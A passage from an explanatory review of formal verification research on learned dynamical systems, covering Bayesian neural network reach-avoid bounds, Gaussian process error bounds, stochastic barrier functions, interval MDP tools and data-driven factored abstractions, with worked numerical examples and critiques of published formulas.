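The algorithm then repeats steps 2 to 5 one time step earlier. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, the kept boxes hold 95% of the posterior, and the noise in each of four state variables stays within its limit with probability 0.99, as in the experiments. The new value is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.82. The noise term alone lowers the bound by about 4% per step, so a state ten steps from the target can't have a bound above 0.67. A wider noise limit would reduce this loss, but step 3 would then have to cover more states.

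The model also draws new weights at every time step, although a real robot obeys the same physics throughout. This can make the system look safer than it is. Suppose the posterior has two equally likely networks, one in which the robot drifts one unit left per step and one in which it drifts one unit right. The robot must stay within five units of its start for ten steps. Whichever network is correct, the robot is outside after six steps. But if the model draws new weights at every step, the drifts mostly cancel, and the calculated probability of staying inside is about 87%.

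### What the calculation achieved

An algorithm can also use the bound to design a controller, by picking the action that maximises it in each cell. In the 2021 experiments, a sliding puck reached its goal in 74% of simulated runs, and the average certified bound was 0.44. Choosing controls to raise the bound increased these figures to 99% and 0.96. The tests covered only starting states near the goal. The bounds also deserve some caution because, with the Gaussian posterior used in these tests, they depend on the kind of box-mass calculation that the group's 2020 code got wrong.

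Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues studied the puck in more detail in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023; published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2024). The puck's state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. The main experiments used HMC instead of a Gaussian posterior. The table compares a controller learned from rewards with one chosen to maximise the bound.

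| Obstacles | Average bound, learned | Average bound, maximised | States with a non-zero bound, learned | States with a non-zero bound, maximised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.212 | 0.789 | 64% | 81% |
| Three | 0.192 | 0.597 | 48% | 62% |
| Zigzag of five triangles | 0.189 | 0.710 | 19% | 91% |

The new controllers also did better in simulation, raising the success rate on the zigzag course from 82% to 100%. Certifying 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores, and computing a new controller took eight.

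The number of cells limits the method. The one-obstacle course used a grid of 35 × 35 × 5 × 5, or 30,625 cells, and halving the cell width in every direction would multiply that by 16. For larger systems, Wicker and colleagues checked a single step at a time, moving the goal along with the robot, and still obtained a bound of 0.5 in 48 dimensions. For a 25-dimensional simulated car, the 2021 paper also checked only whether a single chosen action avoids taking the car further from its goal. These results show that bound propagation works with many inputs, but they don't certify a whole journey.

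With 12 neurons per layer, the average bound fell from 0.811 for one layer to 0.763 for two and 0.621 for three. When Wicker and colleagues drew more samples from the three-layer BNN, the computation took one and a half times as long and the bound rose to 0.867, above the original one-layer figure. Much of the earlier drop must therefore have come from taking too few samples rather than from the added depth.

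### Safety without a time limit

Another group, at IST Austria, took the opposite approach to BNN safety. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) assumed that the system's equations are known and free of noise, and that the BNN is the controller. They wanted certainty that the system would stay safe forever, arguing that even a 99.9% guarantee is insufficient when millions of vehicles are on the road.

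An unmodified BNN usually can't meet this standard. A Gaussian posterior gives every set of weights some probability, including weights that would steer a car into a wall. If the chance of a disastrous action is one in 10,000 at each step, the chance of avoiding one for 10,000 steps is about 37%, and this chance tends to zero as the number of steps grows. Lechner and colleagues therefore changed the BNN to reject any weights outside a box around their means.

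To show that the box is safe, they look for a set of states that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the system can't leave, whichever weights in the box it uses. A second neural network learns to classify states as inside or outside this set. A solver then searches for a counterexample, such as a state inside the set from which the system can leave it. If the solver finds one, the second network trains on it and the search starts again. If no counterexample exists, the system is safe for all time.

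They tested an unstable linear system, a pendulum and a collision-avoidance task, each with two or three state variables. When every layer of the controller was Bayesian, the largest boxes they could verify extended 0.5 standard deviations from the mean for the linear system and 1.5 for the other two. The first guess failed in all but one case, so retraining on counterexamples was essential.

With 100 independent weights, a box that extends 1.5 standard deviations either way keeps less than a millionth of the posterior probability. The safe controller is therefore much less random than the trained BNN. This may not matter for a controller, where randomness is mainly useful for exploration, but it would be a serious fault in a model of the dynamics, where the spread represents the uncertainty left by the data. Wicker and colleagues' method keeps the whole posterior and allows noise, but it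 gives only a probability over a limited time.

### Starting from data alone

Laurenti began working with Lahijanian's group in Boulder before moving to Delft. In *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) considered a system whose next state is $f(x, a)$, where $x$ is the current state, $a$ is the action, and $f$ is unknown. The engineer has only noisy measurements of where the system went from various states. To their knowledge, their method was the first abstraction-based verification method that didn't assume known dynamics.

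They fitted a GP to the data for each action and each state variable. A GP reports its own uncertainty, but that figure is only reliable if $f$ really is a random draw from the GP, which they didn't want to assume. They used a theorem that bounds the actual error:

$$P\big(|\mu(x) - f(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x)\ \text{ for every } x\big) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the GP's mean and standard deviation, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure, and $\beta$ is a multiplier that grows as $\delta$ shrinks.

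The error bound then goes into the intervals of an IMDP. Suppose a system has one state variable, and the GP's mean sends every point of a cell to somewhere between 2.3 and 2.5. The true next state lies between 2 and 3 as long as the error is below 0.3. If the theorem gives this a probability of at least 0.95, the transition to the cell from 2 to 3 gets the interval [0.95, 1]. The system can only land in the cell from 3 to 4 if the error is at least 0.5. If the chance of that is at most 0.01, the interval is [0, 0.01]. If the mean instead ranged from 2.9 to 3.1, both cells would get the uninformative interval [0, 1], which happens less often with smaller cells.

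*Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) proves which error margin gives the narrowest interval for each pair of cells. It also extends the method from safety to more complex requirements, such as "reach D without visiting O, with probability at least 0.95". The extended method sorts the starting cells into those that satisfy the requirement, violate it or remain undecided. On a linear example, 100 measurements were enough to classify some cells. As the data grew to 2,000 points, the undecided region shrank towards the size it has when the equations are known.

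All of their examples had two state variables. The largest used 16,384 cells and took 91.2 hours on an eight-core machine. A third variable at the same resolution would require 128 times as many cells and, at the same time per cell, about 16 months of computing. Adding data doesn't always help either, because the bounds on the GP become looser for the same amount of computation.

Probabilities such as the 0.95 in the example measure confidence in the fitted model, because $f$ itself is not random. If the model is wrong about a cell, its prediction for that cell will fail every time. *Strategy Synthesis for Partially-known Switched Stochastic Systems* (2021) extended the approach to systems with randomness in their motion, and to choosing a controller as well as checking one.

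### Barrier functions for neural models

A stochastic barrier function bounds the risk without following the system from step to step. It assigns each state a number $B(x)$, which works like a danger score and must satisfy four conditions:

- $B(x)$ is never negative;
- $B(x) \ge 1$ in every unsafe state;
- $B(x) \le \eta$ in every starting state;
- from any safe state, the expected value of $B$ rises by at most $\beta$ in one step.

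This $\beta$ is unrelated to the multiplier in the GP theorem. After $H$ steps, the expected score is at most $\eta + \beta H$, if the clock stops as soon as the system becomes unsafe. Every run that became unsafe contributes a score of at least 1 to that average, so the fraction of such runs can't exceed the average. Hence

$$P(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge 1 - (\eta + \beta H).$$

With $\eta = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.001$ and $H = 50$, the bound is 1 − (0.02 + 0.05) = 0.93. Over 1,000 steps, the same barrier gives no guarantee because the risk term is 0.02 + 1 = 1.02, which exceeds 1. If $\beta$ were zero, the bound would be 0.98 for any number of steps.

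Finding a good $B$ is difficult. The older approach restricts it to polynomials that are sums of squares. These can't be negative, and an optimiser can search them efficiently. The approach works directly only when the system's equations are polynomials too. In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022), Rayan Mazouz, Laurenti, Lahijanian and others extended it to systems modelled by neural networks, by enclosing the network between piecewise linear functions. Frederik Baymler Mathiesen, Laurenti and a colleague made the barrier itself a neural network in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2023). A network can take more complicated shapes than a polynomial, but training produces only a candidate barrier, so a verifier must then check that it meets the four conditions everywhere.

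*Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) compared polynomial and neural barriers on a two-variable linear system with an irregularly shaped safe set, then introduced a faster alternative. Over ten steps, a polynomial of degree 30 gave a safety bound of 0.075 in 197 seconds, while a neural barrier gave 0.93 but took an hour. The polynomial's bound was low because of its limited shape, so a low bound isn't evidence that the system is dangerous.

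### The model and the real system

The main objection to this line of work is that a proof about a learned model may not hold for the real system. Samari, Abate and colleagues raise it in their July 2026 survey, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*. They write that the mismatch between a fitted model and the true dynamics "remains difficult to quantify", and that this mainly confines such methods to linear systems and particular classes of nonlinear ones. Abate also worked on the BNN papers, so the criticism comes partly from within Laurenti's research network.

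The objection is strongest against the BNN results. Wicker and colleagues state that their bounds hold only for the posterior that training produced. An overconfident model can therefore get a better certificate. On the one-obstacle course, they compared HMC with variational inference, which tends to underestimate uncertainty. Variational inference gave uncertainty 5 to 10 times lower than HMC, and its average bound for the learned controller was 0.399, compared with 0.212 for HMC.

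The network's main response is to use GP error bounds, which limit the distance between the model and $f$ itself. These bounds rest on assumptions about the noise and $f$. The 2020 paper assumes that the measurement noise never exceeds a fixed limit, while the 2022 paper assumes that large errors are at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. Both assume that $f$ belongs to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a class of functions determined by the GP's kernel, and that its norm in this space is at most some number $B$. The norm is large when the function varies more sharply than the kernel suggests. Measurements alone can't establish $B$, because $f$ could always have a sharp bump between the measured points.

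In 2022, Jackson and colleagues tried to remove the guesswork with a formula that sets $B$ to the largest absolute value of $f$ divided by the square root of the smallest kernel value. As printed, the formula is wrong, because a function can stay small and still vary sharply. One counterexample uses the standard squared-exponential kernel, scaled so that its largest value is 1, on an interval whose two ends have a kernel value of 0.9. The class contains a function that falls from 1 to −1 across this interval and has a norm of about 4.5, but the formula gives a limit of 1.05.

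The printed multiplier $\beta$ is also a problem because it is proportional to the noise level in both papers. With exact measurements it would be zero, and the GP's mean would have to equal $f$ everywhere after a handful of data points, which is impossible. At the experiments' noise level of 0.01, this factor makes the error bound about a hundred times smaller. The method for constructing the intervals still holds, since it works with any valid error bound, but safety figures computed with these constants lack a proof. The agreement with known equations on the linear example is encouraging but does not prove those figures correct.

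In *Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise with Applications to Safety Certification* (AAAI 2025), Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian returned to the problem and derived new bounds for noise that can't exceed a fixed limit, a reasonable assumption for many physical disturbances. They still assume a limit on the norm of $f$. An engineer may be able to justify that assumption for a drone in calm air, but with the usual smooth kernels it fails for a car that drives from dry road onto ice, because the dynamics change abruptly.

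Samari and colleagues concentrate on methods that work directly from recorded data, without a model. These methods also need assumptions about behaviour the data don't contain, such as a limit on how fast the dynamics can change from one state to another. If that limit is too low, the guarantee fails in the same way as a GP bound whose $B$ is too small.

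## 2023 to 2026: error bounds, faster tools and use by other groups

A computer can rarely calculate exactly with a learned model, even one that describes the real system well. A BNN's output for a single input is a complicated distribution, and so is a robot's position after a few noisy steps. Engineers replace such distributions with simpler ones, usually without knowing how much this changes the answer. Steven Adams, one of Laurenti's doctoral students in Delft, worked on bounding that error. Another, Frederik Baymler Mathiesen, worked on making finite abstractions faster to solve and smaller to store.

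### Replacing a network's output with a mixture

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024), in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, replace a BNN's output distribution with a weighted mixture of Gaussians and prove a limit on the error. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, in the version that squares distances:

$$W_2(p,q) = \Big(\min\; \mathbb{E}\,\|x - z\|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

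where the minimum runs over all ways of pairing draws $x$ from $p$ with draws $z$ from $q$. If $p$ always gives 0 and $q$ gives 0 or 2 with equal probability, half of the mass has to move two units, so the distance is √(0.5 × 4), or about 1.41.

A small distance means that the averages and spreads are close, but the probabilities of events can still differ widely. An output that is always 0.999 and one that is always 1.001 are only 0.002 apart, yet only the second exceeds 1. A safety claim therefore needs a margin. If the distance is at most 0.1, the best pairing moves at most 4% of the mass (0.1²/0.5²) further than 0.5. If the mixture then stays at least 0.5 inside the safe boundary with probability 0.98, the network's output is safe with probability at least 0.94.

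The method works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Combine the fixed input with the first layer's Gaussian weights, which gives a Gaussian distribution.
2. Replace this distribution with a finite list of points, each carrying the probability of the region closest to it.
3. Apply the activation function to each point.
4. Combine each point with the next layer's random weights. Every point becomes a Gaussian, so the result is a mixture.
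5. If the mixture has too many components, merge similar ones, then return to step 2.

Only steps 2 and 5 introduce errors, and the method computes a limit on each. To add the errors up, Adams and colleagues use the triangle inequality, by which the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. At each layer, the total error is therefore at most the error inherited from earlier layers plus the error just added. The next layer can stretch this total by at most some factor $L_k$, which depends on its weights and activation function. If $e_k$ is the inherited error, $m_k$ the error from merging and $d_k$ the error from using points, then

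$$e_{k+1} = L_k\,(e_k + m_k + d_k), \qquad e_1 = 0.$$

In the paper's small example, the two factors are 0.5 and 0.41. Five points represent the first distribution with an error of 0.23, which the first factor reduces to 0.115. Merging then adds 0.02, and the second set of points adds at most 0.22, so the final error is at most 0.41 × (0.115 + 0.02 + 0.22), or about 0.15. If both factors were 3, the same errors would give a bound of 2.79.

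This stretching makes the bounds loose for deeper networks. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, the measured error was 0.0006 of the output's typical size, while the proven bound was 0.053. With a second layer, the measured error was 0.0013 and the bound was 0.45. For one convolutional network trained with dropout on CIFAR-10, the measured error was 0.27 and the bound was 180. On this scale, a network that always outputs zero is at a distance of 1 from the mixture, so a bound above 1 gives very little information. Using more points can make the bound as small as the user likes, but in the worst case the number needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer.

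In 2018, the Oxford group could apply its GP guarantee to real neural networks only as an approximation, with an unknown error. The mixture result bounds the error of this kind of approximation, but only at a finite set of inputs. A robustness certificate has to cover every image near a given one, so this method doesn't replace the box methods or BNN-DP.

It is also useful before training. Bayesian learning starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights before the network has seen any data, and the default prior tends to produce nearly flat functions. Adams and colleagues adjusted the prior until the network's random functions resembled those of a chosen GP. For a network with two layers of 128 neurons and a quickly varying GP, this cut the estimated distance between the network and the GP from 0.69 to 0.43, compared with 0.53 for an earlier method by Tran and colleagues.

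### Following a distribution through time

*Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti, 2025) treats time steps much as the earlier paper treats layers. At each step, the method replaces the current distribution with points, moves each point according to the system's equations, and adds the noise, which gives another mixture. The starting distribution and the noise may be uncertain, as long as each is within a known Wasserstein distance of a known mixture.

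How the error bound grows over a long run depends on whether the system pulls nearby states together. If each step multiplies distances by at most 0.8 and adds an error of 0.05, the total error never exceeds 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25, however long the system runs. If each step can multiply distances by 1.2 instead, the bound exceeds 9 after 20 steps.

*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) uses lists of points instead of mixtures, and its tests include a nonlinear system with ten state variables. An abstraction of that system with 20 cells per variable would need about ten trillion cells, whereas this method puts points only where there is substantial probability. The method describes where the system is likely to be at each step, but a safety probability also depends on whether the system left the safe set along the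 way.

*discretize_distributions* (Adams, Alwash and Laurenti, 2025) describes the Python package that carries out the step from distributions to points. The user supplies a Gaussian mixture and a number of points, and the package returns the points, their probabilities and, where it can compute one, a certified error. Increasing the number of points from 10 to 10,000 cut the error from 0.467 to 0.020 for a two-dimensional mixture, but only from 0.325 to 0.101 for the 256-dimensional output of a BNN layer. Each calculation took less than three seconds on a laptop.

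### Solving and storing IMDPs

Mathiesen's first tool, *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024), made the IMDP calculation faster. It is a package in the Julia programming language that runs on ordinary processors and on graphics processors, which carry out thousands of simple operations at once. The work is easy to split between states because each state's update is independent of the others. Distributing the spare probability within one update is harder, because it seems to require handling the successors one at a time.

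They solved this with running totals. In the pessimistic calculation from the first section, the spare probability is 0.3, and the successors, from worst to best, have room for 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The running totals of the room before each successor are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which leave 0.3, 0.1 and 0 of the spare probability. Each successor takes as much of what is left as it has room for, so the shares are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The shares can now be computed in parallel, and fast parallel methods for running totals already existed.

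On 35 models from the literature, the version of IntervalMDP.jl for ordinary processors was on average two to four times faster than existing tools. The largest model took 6,865 seconds with bmdp-tool and 1,235 seconds with PRISM. IntervalMDP.jl took 372 seconds on an ordinary processor and 30 seconds on a graphics card, 41 times faster than PRISM and 228 times faster than bmdp-tool. Kwiatkowska's PRISM and Lahijanian's bmdp-tool, both from the network, were the only other tools for IMDPs that the three authors knew of.

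Even a fast tool needs the model to fit in the computer's memory. If each of four state variables is divided into 20 parts, the grid has 20⁴, or 160,000, cells. An ordinary "flat" IMDP needs up to 160,000 probability intervals for every state and action, one for each cell where the system might land. But if the noise affects each variable independently, the probability of landing in a cell is the product of four probabilities, one per variable. A factored IMDP stores intervals for these instead, so it needs only 4 × 20, or 80, per state and action. With two eight-byte numbers per interval, the full flat model would take about 410 gigabytes for each action, and the factored model about 0.2. In practice the difference is smaller, because programs don't store transitions that can't happen.

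Factoring can also tighten the bounds. Suppose a system with two variables moves left with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and, independently, moves up with a probability in the same range. Each of the four combinations then has a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. A flat IMDP keeps only these four intervals, so the adversary may give 0.34 to each of the two combinations that move left and 0.16 to each of the others. The total probability of moving left is then 0.68, which a factored IMDP rules out because it keeps the true maximum of 0.6.

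Planning researchers had used factored models since the 1990s, and Mathiesen, Sofie Haesaert and Laurenti applied the idea to IMDP abstractions in a 2025 HSCC conference paper. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) credit that line of research with lower memory use and often better accuracy. Factoring doesn't reduce the number of states, so size still becomes a problem for larger systems.

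### Do finer grids reach the true probability?

Faster tools allow smaller cells, but smaller cells are worth the extra computation only if they bring the bounds closer to the true values. In *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) studied this question for abstractions and stochastic barrier functions. They showed that both approximate the same backward calculation, which has the same form as the reach-avoid calculation for BNN models, with the unsafe set $U$ in place of the target. It gives the probability of becoming unsafe, which is subtracted from one to get the safety probability. A computer generally can't do this calculation exactly because it covers infinitely many states.

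The barrier method starts from a function that is at least as large as the indicator $\mathbf{1}_U$ (1 on $U$ and 0 elsewhere). It then replaces each exact average with a single allowance per step, the $\beta$ in the barrier bound. An abstraction keeps the backward calculation but uses one worst-case value per cell.

The barrier method loses accuracy because the worst state sets the allowance for all of them. Laurenti and Lahijanian's example is a point that starts within 0.25 of zero and takes ten random steps with a standard deviation of 0.1. It is safe as long as it stays between −1 and 1. From the very edge, the chance of stepping outside is about one half. If the barrier is simply $\mathbf{1}_U$, then $\beta$ is 0.5, and ten steps use up an allowance of 5 when anything above 1 is useless. Yet most runs never go near the edge. Smoother barriers do better, but only up to a point:

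| Method | Guaranteed safety probability |
|---|---|
| Barrier equal to $\mathbf{1}_U$ | 0 |
| Neural barrier | 0.802 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 4 | 0.828 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 16 | 0.839 |
| Abstraction, cells 0.1 wide | 0.751 |
| Abstraction, cells 0.02 wide | 0.975 |
| True value | 0.988 |

They proved that, on a uniform grid over a bounded safe set, the abstraction's bound converges to the best achievable safety probability as the cells shrink. Barriers of this type have no such guarantee in general. The abstraction's drawback is the number of cells it needs, which was 100 for the finer grid in this one-variable example.

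In April 2026, Lahijanian and Gracia, a colleague in Boulder, published *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, which seems to contradict the convergence theorem. They found that IMDPs built from reachable sets lack a convergence guarantee. The two results concern intervals obtained in different ways. Laurenti and Lahijanian assume the exact smallest and largest transition probabilities over each cell, which are available for some systems, including some with Gaussian noise added to the motion. For general nonlinear systems, most methods instead divide the noise into small pieces and, for each piece, enclose all the states the system could reach from the cell.

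Suppose the noise is divided into 100 pieces, each with probability 0.01, and each piece's enclosure overlaps three neighbouring cells. None of these cells is certain to receive the 0.01, so every lower bound is zero. If three enclosures overlap each cell, every upper bound is 0.03. The adversary can then put all the probability on the worst 34 of the 100 cells, even if they are far apart. Halving the size of the cells and pieces gives 200 cells with upper bounds of 0.015, and the adversary can still put all the probability on the worst third.

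A set-valued Markov decision process avoids this by recording which cells each piece of noise can lead to. Each piece's 0.01 of probability must go to one of that piece's three cells, so the adversary can move it by only a few cell widths, a distance that shrinks to zero with the cell size. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that these models converge to the true probability. Their proof also covers temporal requirements, such as visiting one region before another, while the 2023 theorem covers only safety. However, they assume bounded noise and a finite set of actions, while the 2023 paper allows unbounded noise and continuous actions. Both papers require the system's behaviour to change gradually from one state to the next, but the 2023 paper places this condition on the transition probabilities and the 2026 paper places it on the equations of motion.

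### Counting transitions instead of fitting a model

By November 2026 Mathiesen had moved to Oxford, where he and Mahdi Nazeri shared lead authorship of the paper on data-driven factored abstractions, with Sadegh Soudjani and Abate as co-authors. Their method counts recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, without fitting a BNN, a GP or any other model.

For each cell and action, the algorithm collects the transitions that start there. Because the guarantee has to cover every point in the cell, the method assumes a known limit on how fast the dynamics can change and uses it to draw a box around each observed next state. The box contains the next state from every other point in the cell under the same noise. The algorithm then handles each variable separately. If 620 of 1,000 boxes lie entirely within a given range of that variable and 780 at least touch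 it, the probability of landing there is roughly between 0.62 and 0.78. A standard statistical correction widens these intervals so that they all hold at once with 95% confidence.

Nazeri and colleagues compared the method with a flat version that several of them had published in 2025. The table shows three of the five test systems, with 1,000 and 25,000 transitions per state and action.

| System | Variables | Flat, 1,000 | Factored, 1,000 | Flat, 25,000 | Factored, 25,000 | Memory saving |
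|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 35.0% | 49.4% | 89.3% | 90.8% | 4.6 times |
| Unicycle | 3 | 0.1% | 26.8% | 86.1% | 92.2% | 15.4 times |
| Planar robot | 4 | out of memory | 50.2% | out of memory | 86.8% | 23.6 times |

The percentages are guaranteed probabilities of reaching the goal. The paper's summary gives the largest improvement as 25 percentage points, although the unicycle's gain with 1,000 transitions is nearly 27. With plenty of data, the improvement is smaller and the main benefit is lower memory use. The flat model of the planar robot would have needed about 80 gigabytes of memory, and the computer had only 18.

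The method needs a lot of data. The planar robot has 810,000 cells and nine actions, so 1,000 transitions for each combination comes to about 7.3 billion. Even the smallest test used 55 million, which a simulator can produce but a physical robot can't. The GP-based method of Jackson and colleagues classified some cells of a two-variable system from only 100 measurements, because in a GP each measurement also provides information about neighbouring states. The counting method does avoid the assumptions about kernels and norms that were a problem for the GP bounds, but it still assumes that the noise is independent and that the limit on the dynamics is correct. Its intervals also come from enclosures, so refining the grid may not make them converge to the true probability.

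### Who has used the work

The November 2026 paper extends the network's factored IMDPs to unknown systems and takes its way of labelling cells partly from the 2019 abstraction paper. Mathiesen and Abate had each helped write one of those earlier works, so the network is mostly developing its own ideas here. Nazeri and Soudjani are newer to the network, although Soudjani and Abate were already publishing together on grids for random systems in 2013. The paper uses the GP papers by Jackson and colleagues only as background.

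The same background references include a 2022 paper on safe learning and planning with IMDPs by Jesse Jiang, Ye Zhao and Samuel Coogan, who are not part of the network. It is weak evidence of influence, because a citation doesn't show who learned from whom and several groups were already using interval models. Coogan had co-written a paper on interval abstractions in 2020, and Lahijanian had published on them with other colleagues in 2015.

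The Wasserstein methods show less sign of outside use. Adams, Alwash and Laurenti write that their approach has proved effective in practice, but the two papers they cite are both from their own group. The clearest cases of outsiders working with the research network's methods remain the two BNN papers by Batten and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues, who went through the code.
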